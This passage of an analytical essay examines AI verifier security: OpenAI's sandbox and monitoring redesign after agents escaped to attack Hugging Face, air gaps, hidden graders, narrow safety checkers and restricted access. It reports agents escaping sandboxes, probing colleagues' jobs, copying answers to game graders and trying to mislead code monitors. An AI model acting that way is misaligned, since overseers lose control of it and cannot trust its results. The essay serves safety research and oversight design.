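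By November the redesign had several layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents sandboxing as one safeguard alongside alignment training and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary, reports that the company learned from the Hugging Face attack that it can't rely on sandboxes alone to restrain highly capable models. Its training environment now combines low-permission sandboxes, virtual machines, and separate limits on the network and cloud systems. OpenAI bans live internet access during training, but employees can still give a finished model access to the internet, internal messages and code. The company then relies more on monitoring and on the model's training.

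OpenAI's new Control Room system can halt any research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get Control Room's permission before it returns an answer. If Control Room fails, the most advanced models stop until it recovers. Another model watches each training run of an advanced model and can order a stop. OpenAI says a monitor of this kind caught the September escape.

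A fast stop wouldn't have helped much on 27 June, because the staff on call saw the activity and decided to let the run continue. Another change addresses that mistake more directly by giving staff 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the experiment. This may interrupt a lot of harmless work, but restarting a harmless run is easier than undoing an attack.

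Monitoring also takes considerable computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could do about a sixth less of the monitored work. Most of the evidence that the monitors work comes from OpenAI, which replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a case in which the model looked through jobs running on OpenAI's computers and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. A replay of known cases is also weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

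OpenAI has agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, access to internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, tests the isolation itself, so the public still depends on OpenAI's account of the barriers.

### What an air gap costs

OpenAI's redesign does not include an air gap around its data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that a real air gap would require research teams to work at data centres around the world. He doubted the extra security would be worth the expense. Staff would also have to carry in every software update and dataset by hand, and inspect anything they took out.

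An agent can't complete a task that depends on a web page nobody copied into its environment. The May agent that first tried to use the shared service as a way out had such a task. An air gap would have stopped that agent from reaching the internet, but it might also make more tasks impossible, which could lead to more attempts to tamper with whatever is inside the environment. A team that disconnects its agents therefore has to check that every task can be done offline, or reward agents for reporting any that can't.

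Stored copies of the web can replace live access for tasks such as finding a fact on a page, but not for learning how a live website responds to a purchase, unless someone builds a convincing imitation. The copies also need protection. OpenAI's training guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend testing every service a model could access, including the internet cache, by attacking it.

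Much verifier research needs no live network connection. DeepSeek trained its proof verifier on a fixed collection of competition problems, which a team could load onto a disconnected machine. Mathematicians could grade the proofs in the same room or on printed copies. Tong and colleagues trained their judge of scientific ideas on pairs of published papers, which could also be stored offline. A judge with 4 billion parameters can run on one well-equipped computer, so an air gap might require little more than a locked room and cause its makers only some inconvenience.

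A verifier that judges whether an AI agent has replicated an experiment is harder to isolate. The agent may need datasets and software packages that the team didn't foresee, and long tasks give it time to look for a way around the limits. The team could run the agent on one network with copied packages and keep the verifier on another, moving only finished work between them. This would protect the verifier with fairly little effort, but the team would still have to contain the agent, which is harder.

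### Why a hidden grader becomes a target

OpenAI's agents tried hard to learn about a grader they couldn't see. This matters for verifiers because researchers often hide the scoring rules to make them harder to game, as *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* did. A model rewarded only for passing has a reason to find out what the verifier checks. If it can also use the network, it may attack whatever machine seems to hold the answer.

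Revealing everything would create a different problem. If the agents had known that OpenAI checked only the flags, they could have submitted the ones they had worked out, and OpenAI would have recorded false successes. This would not have hurt anyone at Hugging Face, but it would have ruined the measurement. Test designers can partly avoid choosing between secrecy and full disclosure by publishing what counts as a valid solution while keeping the code and individual judgements private. Removing unsolvable tasks would also help, since those tasks gave the agents most of their reason to cheat.

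The grader should also run where the agent can't reach it and return as little information as the experiment allows. A single score after the run reveals less than a detailed explanation at every step. However, detailed feedback often makes training more effective, so limiting it may make the verifier less useful as a reward signal.

Hiding the grader also won't help if the grader rewards the wrong thing. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Beren described this weakness, in which an agent gets the same score whether it solves the task or steals the answer. OpenAI's guidelines now call for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders,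 so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its plans from the monitors.

How much secrecy a verifier needs depends on what it checks. The payroll gateway's rule and proof would be public, so an agent would learn nothing useful by breaking in to read them. A general verifier of research quality has no such rule to publish, and its makers would have to hide it from rivals and from the agents it grades, which could learn to fool it.

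## Whether a verifier can be confined to one safety property

Narrow targeting is an attempt to build more safety tools like the payroll gateway. A team writes down one safety property, builds a checker for that property alone, and shows that training on the checker's score does little to improve a model's general ability. The last step requires an experiment, because a model can learn a great deal from even a very simple checker.

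### What a score can teach

Suppose a program checks each action an AI agent proposes against a list of approved actions and returns 1 if the action is listed and 0 if it isn't. If a developer used that score as the only reward, the agent could score 1 every time by repeating one harmless action from the list. Every attempt would then get the same score, no attempt would beat the average, and training would stop changing the model.

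An agent trained against a model that judges whether research is sound can't pass easily. It has to choose better controls and interpret its results more carefully, or else learn which mistakes the model misses. The model can keep separating better attempts from worse ones for as long as the agent has more to learn about research.

Developers would normally combine a permission check with a reward for getting work done. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tried this on a 4-billion-parameter model, using simulated jobs in which the model could earn more reward by breaking a stated limit, such as a cap on calls to an outside service. One copy earned reward for work alone. Another also lost a fixed amount if the record showed any violation. Such a penalty makes obedience the better strategy only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the limit.

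| Result on the outside-service jobs | Before training | Trained for work alone | Trained for work, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule, small allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done, small allowance (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, large allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The reward for work accounts for most of the gain in ability, and the penalty for most of the obedience. With the large allowance, the penalised copy did slightly less work than the one trained for work alone. The obedience also carried over to 32 unseen tasks in which the rules for approval changed partway through. Copies trained for work alone finished the job without a violation in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for penalised copies, and both did all the work. A narrow checker ought to behave this way, although Shen didn't train a copy on the penalty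 by itself.

In a less reassuring result, Shen trained a model on repair jobs where the reward depended on reports that the agent could manipulate. Training for reward alone pushed the reported score close to its maximum while the amount of real repair fell. Shen then tested copies trained only on these jobs on a resource-allocation task. When the rules allowed full use of the resources, the copy that had been penalised for manipulating reports did more real work than the unpenalised one (0.646 against 0.572), probably because the penalty removed the shortcut and the copy had to learn the job. A checker that only catches cheating can therefore make somebody else's general reward work better. Shen used one small model, so the size of the effect in stronger models is unknown.

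### What a formal proof covers

*Containment Verification* shows how much a permission check can cover. Its test case is PocketFlow, a very small program for running AI agents, whose interface accepts four kinds of action. The proof covers three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, may use only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps.

The proof treats the AI as an empty procedure that can return any action the interface accepts. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, first confirms that a simplified model of PocketFlow obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions. It then confirms that every step of a more detailed model matches a permitted step of the simplified one. Since the two models start in matching states and each step keeps them matched, no sequence of actions can break the rules. Dafny took 1.2 to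 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has no route around the interface, such as the services through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet.
- The written rules say what the team meant, and the detailed model matches the program that actually runs. The model leaves out timing, simultaneous processes and hardware faults.
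- Dafny, its compiler and the short piece of code that passes the AI's actions to PocketFlow all work correctly.

The guarantee also depends on which tools the team approves. If one of them is a general command line, the agent can do almost anything with it and still obey the rules.

An agent could still use an approved tool to send a false report, or fill its workspace with bad research, without breaking any of the three rules. A model trained with the check as its reward signal would learn little beyond which actions PocketFlow refuses.

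A proof can also be correct but useless. In this project, language models wrote the formal specifications, and three automatic tests screened for ones that were too weak. One specification for a document-retrieval agent passed all three tests even though it didn't restrict which documents the agent read. The standard template had a place to record tool calls but none for documents, and a language model that could see the agent's code left the tool-call record empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list then held because there were no recorded calls. When the language model worked without seeing the code, it recorded the documents as tool calls, so the rule applied to them. A person still has to check that a specification restricts the right thing, which is easier when there are only three short rules.

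### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Many safety properties concern how a model behaves, so teams have to test for them instead of proving them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find training methods that improve a model's results on such tests. They chose ten failures that other researchers had already studied widely.

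| Failure | What the tests looked for |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model knows to be false |
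| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling doubt |

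For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. For each test it calculated

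share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

and combined the shares with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test fails to improve. Agents could see these scores and one another's methods, but not the test questions. They also couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also mostly did well when another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure.

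Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. A fairer reading is that the agents can try many more ideas than people can. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

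A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the format of a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code (some cases fell into more than one group). None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt. But the 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, which may share the agents' blind spots, made the final decision on each case.

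The individual tests were very narrow. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% on a second test of the same failure and −11.9% on a third. Teams scored on a single jailbreak test found methods that barely changed the results of other tests. Some methods simply taught the model to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. A score that only helps people improve results on its own test is safe to share, but it may not make a model much safer. Chen and colleagues did get fixes that generalised when they combined several tests of one failure.

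Optimizing for the combined scores still gave the models little general ability. Results on MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge, stayed flat or rose for eight of the ten reported methods. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The check on general ability was meant to reject methods that seriously damaged it, but it could miss a loss of about 11 points. It wouldn't have rejected a method for making a model more capable.

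The search system is much more general than its tests. Chen and colleagues published the code, and someone could replace the tests for the ten failures with tests of hacking or mathematics and leave most of the system unchanged. A team that confines each checker to one property may therefore still need to contain the agents that use it.

### Why known failures are the easier case

People had already decided what counted as sycophancy or a jailbreak, written test questions and checked examples by hand. In open-ended safety research, deciding what to measure is a large part of the work. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about mistakes that human judges all miss applies mainly to that part, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to it. There is no test for an unknown failure, so the agents would have no results to improve. Other failures might appear only after a model has worked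 for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes.

In an early experiment under more realistic conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to reduce all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The search had selected that model using the same kind of audit, so the 65% is probably too high. The audit also covered only the ten failures, so it can't show that the model was nearly as safe as the released version in general.

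### How far training against one verifier spreads

Experiments outside safety show that a simple verifier can have broad effects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a verifier that only compared the final answer with an answer key. The problems included almost no programming, yet the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. The model also improved at conversation, but a copy trained on chat requests with a general reward model improved much more. That copy, trained without an answer key, did about as well in mathematics as the first model.

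Yin and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may be existing ability that the training brought out. They found that the gains on one mathematics test came from fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier answers, but they didn't analyse the programming results in the same way.

A short, precise rule is no evidence that a verifier is narrow. Comparing an answer with a key is about as simple as looking up an action on an approved list, but a model can satisfy the list by avoiding actions that aren't on it, whereas it can satisfy the key only by solving the problem.

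The amount of transfer also depends on the training subject. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained models on one of six subjects at a time and tested them on the others. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training in mathematics raised it by only 5.0. If a checker for one subject has little effect elsewhere, a team can't assume that a checker for another subject will also have little effect.

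Several narrow verifiers may also have a broad effect when a developer trains a model with them together. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), each theorem had its own verifier. Reinforcement learning with these verifiers raised a model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 83% to 88%. Training the model to imitate examples didn't raise the score. A team that releases a set of safety verifiers should therefore test what a model can learn from the whole set.

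A verifier can also be useful in settings its makers didn't train it for. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Its two versions ranked ahead of every rival on two sets of tasks outside their training, although each needed a helper to collect evidence from the new environment. A safety team would welcome this if the verifier still checked the same property, but not if it had learned to judge success at tasks in general.

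### Safety scores that track capability

The worry that safety tests really measure capability predates these experiments. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of language models a set of ordinary ability tests and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

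Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2% with general capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 77.7% and 88.8% for two tests that researchers use to study scalable oversight. A developer could train a larger model, score better on all four tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Sycophancy had a negative correlation, at −66.8%. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of what a model knows tend to follow capability more than tests of how it is inclined to behave, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

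The exact definition of a safety property can determine whether a verifier checks only that property. Ren and colleagues found that a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score, which also rewards a model for knowing the answer, had a 95.5% correlation. A team that used the Brier score to build a calibration verifier would have built something close to an accuracy verifier.

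These correlations compare finished models, so they don't show what happens when someone trains a model against the score, which is what matters for containment. A more capable model might do better on a safety test even if training on that test taught it nothing else. A low correlation is no guarantee of confinement either, because a checker that prevents cheating could improve training even if its own score doesn't track capability. Chen and colleagues later provided more direct evidence by training models to improve safety scores, and they found little sign of wider gains.

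### A test for narrowness

The payroll team planned to train a small model on its verifier's verdicts and look for gains on unrelated tasks. Yin and colleagues' experiment shows how to separate the effect of the reward from that of the problems. A safety team could adapt the earlier comparison between verifiers by training five copies of one model with different rewards:

- the safety checker's score alone
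- random scores, with the same share of passes
- an ordinary reward for completing tasks
- the ordinary reward combined with the safety checker
- the score of a general verifier

The difference between the first two copies shows what the model learns from the checker's verdicts, apart from any effect of the training process itself. The third and fourth show whether the checker makes another reward more effective, as Shen's penalty seems to have done. The last copy, trained with a general verifier, shows whether the experiment can detect a gain on unrelated tasks. If there is none, the training was too short or the tests were too weak.

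The tests have to be large enough to detect a small gain. For two models that each answer about 70% of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a 5-point gain. With 4,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces it further. The team should set the largest acceptable gain in advance and call the checker narrow only if the entire margin of error around the measured gain falls below that limit.

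Yin and colleagues' runs each took between 2.6 and 3.4 hours on one machine with eight chips. At that rate, repeating all five versions three times would take about two days, which is little work compared with building a secure laboratory. The unrelated tests should include dangerous skills such as finding software faults, since a checker could help an attacker even if it were useless for teaching mathematics. If the checker explains its verdicts, the team should also train copies on the explanations.

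A pass would apply only to the models and training methods in the experiment. A stronger model might learn more from the same score, and a developer might combine the checker with problems the team never tried. The team would need to repeat the test as models improve.

### Properties that are hard to write down

The most serious objection to narrow targeting is that it suits the properties people worry about least. A list of approved addresses is easy to state, but people also want to know whether an AI is honest and whether it is doing what they intended. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that such aims have no single fixed definition. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. Values differ between groups and change over time, partly because of AI itself.

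Großmann adds that a clear definition wouldn't be enough. Checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For sufficiently general systems, no program, however slow, can answer such questions in every case. These results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that narrow problems, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, may be solvable under limited conditions. *Containment Verification* avoids the difficulty by proving nothing about the neural network, which is also why truthfulness and deception are outside its scope.

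The best reply is to check a smaller property that captures part of what people mean by honesty. MASK, one of the tests Chen and colleagues used, elicits a model's belief in a neutral setting and then pressures the model to say something else. If the second answer contradicts the first, the test counts it as a lie. The result doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so the test avoids much of the overlap with general knowledge that Ren and colleagues found in TruthfulQA. The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap on the deception tests. Shen's repair jobs suggest another partial property, that a report must rest on evidence about the current version of the work. A program can check this from the records without judging the agent's motives.

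Neither property is the same as honesty. A model that tells the same lie in both settings would pass MASK, and an agent could attach up-to-date evidence to a misleading summary. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms and note that a fix for one may not work for the other. A safety case that relies on such a checker should therefore cover only the part of honesty that the checker measures.

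Some of these partial properties also need a general verifier. A program can compare version numbers, but deciding whether a paragraph contradicts an earlier statement requires a model that understands language, and anyone who has that model can ask it other questions. A team that specifies only a narrow property may therefore still have a general verifier to protect.

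## What restricted access achieves and what it costs

A team protecting a general verifier must decide who may use it and how much of it they may see. The team can withhold several things, but people can get around each restriction.

| What the team withholds | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running or altering a copy without limits | Training on the verdicts, if outsiders can send queries |
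| Code | Reusing the method without further work | Experts can write their own version from a description |
| Training data | Cheaply retraining the same verifier | Others can collect similar data, especially from published work |
| Queries | Using the verdicts for any purpose | Staff can misuse the verifier, and thieves can copy it |
| Results | Learning which approach worked | Another team can make the same discovery |
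| The existence of the work | Attracting rivals and thieves | A leak can still reveal it, and outsiders can't check it in the meantime |

Many companies keep a model's weights private and let customers send it queries. This offers much less protection for a verifier, because a rival developer can get the verdicts it wants through those queries.

### When verdicts are enough

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, so a developer can use a verifier running on someone else's computers to train its own model.

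Making a verifier's verdicts less reliable wouldn't stop a developer from training on them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need exact verification, only verdicts that favor right answers on average, a distinction the newsletter MINT Research attributes to the commentator Samuel Hammond. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If its owner reverses one verdict in five at random, it accepts 74% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. Right answers still pass about three times as often, so a developer can train on the verdicts by making more attempts. Honest users, meanwhile, get a reversed verdict one time in five.

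Rate limits work better. Yin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 mathematics problems in about three hours. With eight attempts at each problem, one pass through that many problems requires 40,000 verdicts. If the verifier's owner allows each account 200 verdicts a day, the pass takes 200 days, although a developer with 20 accounts could finish in ten.

The developer could also save the verdicts and use them to train an unrestricted verifier. At 200 a day, collecting one verdict on each of DeepSeek's 17,503 competition problems would take under three months. Collecting 720,341 verdicts, the number of pairs used to train Tong and colleagues' judge, would take almost ten years. The protection therefore depends on how many examples it takes to train a usable copy, which the owner may not know.

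Coarse answers help contain a verifier only if they are very coarse. A yes or no for each answer is enough for a developer to train a model by keeping the accepted attempts and discarding the rest. The owner could instead report how many answers in a batch of 100 passed, so that the developer wouldn't know which ones to reinforce. A developer could still learn the verdict on one answer by submitting it with 99 that are sure to fail, but each verdict would then take 100 submissions. The count would be enough for a safety team that wants to know how often its agents make mistakes, but not for one that needs to find the faulty experiment.

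Logging lets the owner look for signs of training, such as thousands of attempts at the same problems with a steadily rising pass rate. A team that corrects its agents' work and resubmits it would produce a similar pattern, so someone would have to investigate. The logs would also contain users' unpublished research, which some would not want to hand over.

### A verifier for sale

Epoch AI already sells restricted access to a set of verifiers. Its benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of math problems that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them. It began with 14 and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Each comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check whether a candidate works, but no known technique can find one that does.

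Anyone can read the problems, but Epoch charges for the checking programs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* confirms that OpenAI was the only buyer when the full benchmark launched in July 2026. Any other party can buy access too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot, promised to grant access uniformly. It requires buyers to report any success to Epoch and to the mathematician who contributed the problem, and gives them joint publication rights. People who haven't paid can email a solution, and Epoch will try to run the program on it.

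Epoch restricts access to help pay for the benchmark, and the danger seems small. AI systems had solved only three of the problems by the end of July, and a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. Some of the programs only check whether whole numbers satisfy an equation, so a competent programmer could write a replacement from the public problem statement. A buyer gains the ability to make unlimited attempts in private, and could use them to search for answers that the program accepts by mistake, a risk Epoch acknowledges. The buyer must report successes, which would reveal such answers if it complied.

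The arrangement also means that Epoch's only known customer for the programs is a company whose models it tests. OpenAI was more closely involved in the original FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of its questions and can see the solutions to all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch alone owns the new benchmark, so OpenAI has less control over it, but the sales still give Epoch a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

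### Choosing users by who they are

AI companies are more selective about who can use their most dangerous models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it formed around the original Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

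Such schemes can give defenders a head start. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster said that many companies with early access to Mythos used it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. But AI developers decide who qualifies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc.

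*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more systematic method for biology, in which the system refuses dual-use questions by default and answers only users who have passed the check required for that topic. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The checks are needed because a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to modify the virus to evade immunity, and the text alone doesn't reveal which. An attacker can also split a harmful request into several ordinary-looking questions.

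An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is an average, though, and a virologist might need clearance for most of her work. The scheme would also link people's names to sensitive questions, and some countries may not issue the necessary certificates. The system is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that software can sort the answers into these categories reliably enough.

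Sorting requests by topic would do little to protect a verifier, because any harm would come from a large number of verdicts, such as 40,000, rather than from a single one. Requiring proof of identity would help more, because a developer couldn't exceed its daily allowance of verdicts by opening accounts under invented names. The owner could offer a small allowance to anyone who proves their identity and a larger one to safety teams that accept inspections.

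### What outside testers get to see

Limits meant to stop misuse also affect the people who check whether a model is safe. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a tester needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels and matches them to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

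| | AL1, "best practice" | AL2, "the state of the art" | AL3, "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters | Also further training on the tester's data, and the probability the model gave each word | Also the model's internal calculations, and training towards goals the tester sets |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, the dual-use topics in its training data, and its safeguards | Also tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | Also the contents of the training data and full internal test reports |
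| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. Outside testers have not yet tried AL3's deepest access on a closed model. Even AL1 would be an improvement in some cases, since testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to find obvious problems with existing tests, but usually not to design new tests or repeat those that failed.

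Testers' access may have become worse. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks for testing (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they quickly used up their allowance. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary.

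More time doesn't fully make up for shallow access, because a hidden weakness may show up in a model's internal calculations but almost never in its answers. But deeper access can also help a tester steal or misuse the model. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and its internal calculations might let someone reconstruct part of it. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing these risks by keeping the weights on the company's servers, recording what testers do and closing their accounts automatically when the work ends. A verifier's owner must also decide how much access to give testers, since a tester who finds a class of bad work that the verifier accepts has also found a way to fool it.

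Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could examine a verifier without taking a copy. They could also find out whether the company was using it to train its own models, which a tester who can only send queries might never learn. Anthropic has promised such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and talking to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

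Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would seem to exclude Accenture. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. Independent funding wouldn't determine who controls the findings. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

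### When governments decide who may test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on companies to volunteer their models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had received Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI and said that only a set of American organisations could use it.

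Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the government wanted to secure American systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with the request if US officials had already finished their own review.

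The United States dropped the request in October, as The Business Times reported on 11 October, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. When Bloomberg asked whether this would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

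The European Union had a similar experience. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and how a US export order ended that access days later. When the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic already had a newer version.

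A missed AISI test can matter because these tests can reveal new capabilities. In April, AISI found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, an American review would only partly replace one by AISI.

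The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel companies to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a regulator could make testing a condition of release in Britain, but it would have little leverage over a model offered only to Americans. Similarly, if a government came to regard a safety team's powerful verifier as a security asset, the team might no longer be free to choose who checked it.

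### How long a restriction lasts

Restricted access buys time. The earlier containment example assumed yearly leak risks of 5% through the computers and 10% through the staff. If there is also an independent 30% chance that another team discovers the method, the chance that it stays exclusive for a year is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 60%

At that rate, it has an even chance of lasting about 16 months. Outside testing can shorten that time. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

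These figures are invented, and the rate of rediscovery is the hardest of them to estimate in practice. One rough guide is Epoch's 2026 estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap varies by subject. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that two security evaluations found that Chinese systems were level with the best American models on cybersecurity.

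But this lag measures what models can do, and a rival may match a model's results without discovering the method behind them. A method for judging research could therefore stay secret for years while open models kept pace by other means. Or the method could already be public, like DeepSeek's method of training on judgements of proofs, while the best verifier built with it remained private.

The value of a four-month delay depends on how people use it. A company with early access to a hacking model can repair its software before attackers get a similar model. For a general verifier, a delay helps only if safety researchers or governments use the time to prepare for the more capable models that others will train.

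### Sharing safety research with a rival state

Governments sometimes want a rival to have a safety tool. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

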